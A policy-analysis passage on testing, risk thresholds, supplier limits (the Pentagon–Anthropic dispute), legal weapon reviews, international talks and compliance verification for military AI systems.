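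Suppose a new defence against attack drones would save four soldiers a month. Three more months of testing have a 20 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 40 people. Testing would save an average of 8 lives, but 12 soldiers would die during the delay, so it is better to field the system now. If an enemy could find the fault and trigger it repeatedly, killing 100 people, testing would save an average of 20 lives and would be worth the delay. The case for speed is strongest when a system meets an immediate need and its failures would be limited. It is much weaker for a new version of a planning model when nobody needs the update urgently.

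Replying to the government in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) agree that many of the old barriers needed to be removed, but argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate the AI it now adopts. In May it raised the number of leading AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in testers, equipment or legal staff. It also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects. As evidence that evaluation matters, they cite HalluLens, a 2025 test in which leading models gave invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the wide range suggests that a buyer cannot assume one model is as reliable as another.

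If nobody has found out how a model fails, they expect operators to lose trust in it and stop using it, as analysts did with the first Maven models in Somalia. A rushed model would then bring no military benefit, so their argument does not depend on valuing safety above speed.

Kane and Chaudhry also object that the June memorandum made assurance a main aim without naming a responsible office or providing money. The memorandum does give the defence secretary, the intelligence director and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks. It also orders the intelligence director and the Pentagon, acting through the agency's head, to submit standard methods for testing AI. But these orders do not make anyone responsible for checking each system. The objection about money is stronger, because the memorandum makes research on reliability and a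 proposed AI test range depend on funds that Congress would have to provide.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, identifies the Pentagon's chief AI officer as the formal overseer of responsible AI, which the armed services and agencies carry out. But since August 2025 that officer has reported to the under secretary for research instead of the deputy secretary. The auditors found 378 reported uses of AI across the Pentagon and recommended clearer roles and more staff.

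NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the office's division for responsible AI had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after release. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But the Pentagon is supposed to notice changed conditions through monitoring, so somebody should plan it before a system enters service.

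Some members of Congress want to turn policy into law, which would put it beyond the Barrier Removal Board's authority. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would do this for the directive's review process. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require ways for people to stop a weapon, records of how it selected its targets, and a central collection of reports on failures and near misses. But the draft relies on the operational test office to judge whether systems can withstand adaptive enemies, and the Pentagon is proposing to cut that office's budget. It was only a committee draft, and both chambers of Congress would have to agree on a final text.

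Senator Ruben Gallego was also concerned about the order to update the directive quickly. He asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026). According to his office, he also asked whether enemies might deliberately cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons so that allies would stop letting American forces use their bases and airspace. Such an accident could help an enemy even if the weapon did no damage to American forces, so allies might also need to see evidence of safety.

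### Whether the public should set the threshold

Khlaaf and Myers West object that the wrong people are deciding how much risk is acceptable. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed some of the first methods of risk analysis. Starr argued that technologists in a democracy should only estimate a risk, leaving the public to decide whether to tolerate it. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks that people accept in ordinary life.

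Risk analysts also distinguish individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of being killed, from societal risk, which is the chance of an event with many deaths. If mistaken drone strikes kill 100 civilians a year in a region of one million people, the average individual risk is one in 10,000, which equals Starr's limit. But if all the strikes hit one district of 50,000 people, the risk there is one in 500. Whoever sets a threshold therefore has to specify whose risk it limits as well as how large that risk may be.

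Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations gave too little weight to individuals and too much to the survival of the state. Khlaaf and Myers West see the same tendency in the argument that an arms race with China justifies weaker standards. They point out that American engineers developed risk thresholds for nuclear technology during an arms race with the Soviet Union. An arms race does not by itself make thresholds impractical, although nuclear plants changed much more slowly than AI models do.

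Their complaint that AI laboratories have redefined "safety" also applies to the term "safety case". A laboratory might use it for an argument that a general model cannot help someone build a biological weapon. Even if sound, that argument is no evidence that the model is safe for a particular military task. Hegseth's phrase "imperfect alignment" shows how the confusion can affect policy, because much of the testing at stake checks whether a system works in rain, under jamming or with a tired crew, rather than whether it pursues the intended aims.

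Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that unsafe systems are insecure, so weaker standards could leave the United States worse off against China. Unsafe systems are often insecure, as the drone's weakness in haze shows, but not always. The F-22s' computers failed when the jets crossed the International Date Line, and an enemy could not have caused that. Adversarial training can also make a model more secure but less safe.

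A serious objection to the proposal for public deliberation is that combat has no agreed threshold for acceptable harm to civilians. The law of war forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, but it sets no numerical limit, and the advantage differs from one attack to the next. The people deliberating may also not be the ones at risk. People who live near a nuclear plant can vote on its regulation and use its electricity, but civilians in a country under attack cannot vote in the attacker's elections. The attacker's voters might accept a risk to foreigners that they would reject for themselves.

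Despite these difficulties, a legislature could still set narrower thresholds. It could cap the rate at which software labels civilian vehicles as targets, require separate test results for unfamiliar conditions, or decide which risks need a minister's approval. It could do so without publishing the conditions in which a particular system fails. The threshold would determine whether commanders could use the system, and the law of war would still govern each attack.

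A second objection is that the alternative to AI may be worse, because tired soldiers and outdated databases also cause mistaken strikes. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety standard because AI fails differently and less predictably. The difference matters, but commanders still have to choose between the methods they have.

Suppose the existing method of finding targets leads to 6 mistaken strikes per 1,000 in any weather. The new software leads to 3 per 1,000 in clear air and 60 in haze. If h is the share of strikes that take place in haze, then

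mistaken strikes per 1,000 = 3 × (1 − h) + 60 × h = 3 + 57h.

The software is safer than the existing method only if haze affects fewer than about 5 per cent of strikes. So the claim that AI is better than the alternative, like any other claim about its performance, holds only under certain operating conditions. Officials can fairly use this claim to defend a system, but they need to compare the two methods in the conditions where the system will operate, including those an enemy can create.

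### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who could decide what Claude was reliable enough to do. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to remove the two limits. The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The company challenged this in court.

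Anthropic's argument about weapons was partly about safety. Amodei said leading AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, and the company offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. On surveillance, it argued that AI could combine scattered personal data on a scale that existing law was not written to handle. A supplier has good reasons to limit how its product is used, because it knows how it trained and tested that product. Makers of ordinary weapons also state the conditions in which their weapons will work.

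The Pentagon replied that the law and the chain of command should determine how it uses its tools. It said it did not intend to conduct illegal mass surveillance or use AI weapons without human involvement, so the company's limits were unnecessary. Officials also feared that a supplier might object during an operation, when commanders had no time to negotiate or switch to another model. Voters do not have the control over a company's terms of service that they have over a government, which they can remove.

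Starr's division of labour supports part of each side's case. A supplier should be able to report that its model fails too often for a particular task, and officials should have to answer that evidence, but the supplier would not decide how much risk the country accepts. The Pentagon would not have sole authority either, because Starr's principle calls for public decisions, and much of this dispute concerned a contract the public could not see. The principle also does not oblige a company to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous.

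American policy has since moved further towards the Pentagon's position. GAO notes that the January strategy had already defined responsible AI as using models without usage limits that could restrict lawful military applications. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company or enemy can disable an AI system that a mission depends on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring highlights this in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

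The rule on changes protects a unit from losing its software during a battle because of sabotage or a commercial dispute. But it could delay an urgent repair if a supplier finds a dangerous fault and officials are slow to approve the fix. The rule on contracts could discourage suppliers from reporting that a model is unsuitable, if they expect officials to treat the warning as an attempt to restrict its use. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to disclose known failures and promising not to penalise them for doing so.

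The Pentagon has eight suppliers instead of one, so it depends less on any single company and can more easily compare models and replace a poor one. This also means that a limit set by one company has little effect if another will accept the work. Lasting limits on military AI would have to come from governments, through their own laws or agreements with each other.

### Legal review of new weapons

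Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but Directive 3000.09 requires one legal review before formal development and another before a weapon enters service.

Reviewers usually assess a weapon in its normal or expected use. This works well for a shell, which behaves much the same from one war to the next. But a recognition model might distinguish tanks from lorries in open country and fail to do so in a town, so lawyers need test results for each environment as well as a description of the weapon. A review of one version may also be of little use in judging the retrained version. The Pentagon's directive requires a legal review of modifications, but somebody has to decide whether new training data count as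 a modification.

The treaty does not require governments to publish their reviews or let outsiders check them. It also describes means of warfare broadly, so it is debatable whether a government must review software that only recommends targets. A government could help without revealing secrets by publishing its review procedure, including which changes in conditions trigger a new review.

### International talks

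Governments have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not. The declaration's 20 principles include human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and thorough testing. It is not legally binding, so even the signatories decide for themselves how much testing is enough.

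The earlier Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, deals more specifically with systems that change. It calls for testing throughout a system's life and, for systems that keep learning, checks that updates have not weakened critical safety features. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but it too is voluntary.

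The main United Nations talks cover only lethal autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023, the treaty's members asked a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference, later scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a binding agreement.

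Most governments want to go further than the consensus rule may allow. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 to support completing the group's work with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution. The General Assembly could start separate negotiations without their consent, as it did on nuclear weapons, but a treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, which might include those with the most advanced weapons.

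The International Committee of the Red Cross has made the proposal that deals most directly with unpredictability. Since 2021, it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and number of attacks, and allow them only where no civilians are present. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene.

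These limits would reduce the range of conditions that a weapon could encounter. A drone that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes is less likely to come across a new kind of roof, a changed front line or a school than one that searches a province for a day. Commanders can also check a small area shortly before the attack, although an enemy can still alter conditions inside it. There is also no agreed test for when a weapon is predictable enough, so two governments could accept the same ban but disagree about whether it covers a model with a 2 per cent error rate.

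China's proposal would prohibit much less. It lists five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, including that people cannot stop them once they start and that they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The learning feature addresses unpredictability, but a weapon apparently has to have all five features to be unacceptable. A drone that picks its own targets and has an off switch would then be acceptable, even if it was bad at recognising lorries.

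### How others could check compliance

Arms control inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell how autonomous a drone is by looking at it. A software update could allow a drone that once needed an operator's confirmation to attack without it. Inspectors would learn more by testing the software, but few governments would let foreign inspectors discover weaknesses, such as a drone failing in haze. Even with full access, inspectors would need tens of thousands of independent images to confirm a very low error rate, and the next retraining could make their results outdated.

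Inspectors could more easily check whether a government followed an agreed process, by asking for proof that officials reviewed each version, set an operating envelope and planned how to monitor the system. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a program, could then help show whether a weapon carried the approved version. Changing even one number in the model will almost certainly change the fingerprint, and inspectors can compare fingerprints without seeing the model. A match would not show that officials were right to approve that version.

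Records of missions could provide evidence about actual use. Suppose a government has promised that operators will confirm every target, but its drones break this rule on 1 per cent of missions. If inspectors examine n randomly chosen records, the chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With 300 records, the chance is about 95 per cent. This works only if the records are complete and nobody can alter them unnoticed. A government that wanted to cheat could leave out the missions that broke the rule, and a small drone may be destroyed before it can send its record. So inspectors would also need a separate count of launches, which governments at war would be reluctant to share.

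Outsiders can check limits on where and how long a weapon operates more easily than they can check its error rate. Witnesses, satellite images and wreckage can sometimes show that a drone attacked far from the permitted area or in a town full of civilians. They are less likely to show whether an operator confirmed the target or whether an enemy had interfered with the software. Investigators would need the weapon's own records to answer those questions, so requiring governments to keep them would be useful even before any treaty gives outsiders access.
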